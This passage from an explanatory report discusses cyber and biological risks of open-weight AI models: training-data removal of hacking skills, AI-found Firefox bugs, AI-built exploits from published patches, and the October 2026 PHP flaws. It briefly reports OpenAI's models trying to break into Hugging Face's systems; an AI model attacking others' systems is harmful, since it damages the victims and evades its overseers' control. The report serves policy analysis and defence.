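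### Taking the hacking out of the model

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This is one of the few safeguards that still has an effect after the weights are public, because nobody can switch it off as they can a filter on the model's output.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

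| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in the removal, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model is also the one that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

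Removing hacking ability from a model probably works poorly because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program and find out why it crashes has most of the skills needed to attack it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of what it removed frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the weights came out.

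Some dangerous biological data may be easier to separate from the rest. AISI tested removing such data in open-weight models that work with proteins, and found that this worked and left other abilities largely intact. But the effect may not last, because someone with the right data could restore the dangerous ability through further training.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and they have some advantages. They can examine their own code openly and test it as often as they like, and one fix can protect millions of users.

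The web browser Firefox is the best-documented example. In two weeks, Anthropic found 22 flaws in it with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe, almost a fifth as many as all the highly severe flaws it had fixed in 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

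Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this both to better models and to its engineers' improved methods for directing them and discarding false alarms. A small project with one unpaid maintainer may not have time to read the reports, let alone build a system to sort them.

Publishing a fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and users are exposed until they install the fix, a period known as the patch gap. Turning a fix into a working attack used to require scarce experts. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Anthropic got similar results with Mythos Preview, which produced eight working attacks from 18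 recent Firefox fixes.

Suppose that each week, half of the computers still at risk install a security fix. If attackers need two weeks to turn the fix into an attack, a quarter of the computers are still exposed when they finish. If AI cuts those two weeks to one day, 91% are still exposed. For that share to fall back to a quarter, half of the remaining computers would have to install the fix every 12 hours instead of every week.

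A browser that updates itself might manage this. A hospital with old equipment probably can't, because it has to check that an update won't break anything important. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who opposes the open release of dangerous abilities, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

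Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in the same article that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face had recently used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems. This shows that open models can be valuable in an emergency, but Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims. Delangue's argument is strongest where defenders share what they learn and act on it quickly.

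### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language which around 70% of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

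The defenders did well to find the flaws first, and no wave of attacks was reported in those five days. But five days is a short time when a quiet intruder may go unnoticed for months, and the decoys show that the attack worked on servers without the fix. We can't tell how much the lack of a reported wave was due to quick patching, to the sites that restricted access or to attackers being busy elsewhere.

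The PHP flaws were among several serious ones disclosed that month, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. If so, there will be too few people to write, check and install fixes.

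So far, attackers may not have needed many new flaws. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) observed in September that opportunistic criminals were doing well enough with years-old flaws, and that the use of previously unknown ones had not risen. This may also be why GPT-5.5's launch did not cause the catastrophe some people expected, an argument Epoch AI attributes to sceptics. The pattern suggests that installing old fixes would currently prevent more crime than finding new flaws, though neither would stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

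### When there is nothing to patch

Software is unusually easy to repair because every copy is the same. An engineer can write one fix, test it and send it to every user, which removes that particular flaw.

Warnings are the closest equivalent to a software update for people's judgement, but they have to reach each person and only partly work. In the experiment described earlier, warning people about persuasive chatbots cut the change in their opinions by about half. Other defences limit what happens after someone has been fooled. A bank can delay an unusual payment, a company can require a second employee to approve a transfer, and a social media platform can remove networks of fake accounts. These measures help more against fraud than against propaganda, because there is no similar way to stop a vote cast by someone who has been misled.

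In biology, a vaccine is the nearest thing to a patch, but it takes far longer to make and distribute. The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world's population had to wait longer. Even 11 months is longer than AISI's estimate of how far open models have recently lagged behind closed ones in hacking. That estimate doesn't cover biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer.

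Biological defence therefore depends more on stopping an attack before it starts and on protections that work against many diseases. Companies that make DNA can screen orders and check customers, and health services can watch for unusual outbreaks. Masks and better ventilation help against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Governments can put all of these measures in place before a dangerous model appears, but doing so takes years and costs money even if no attack happens.
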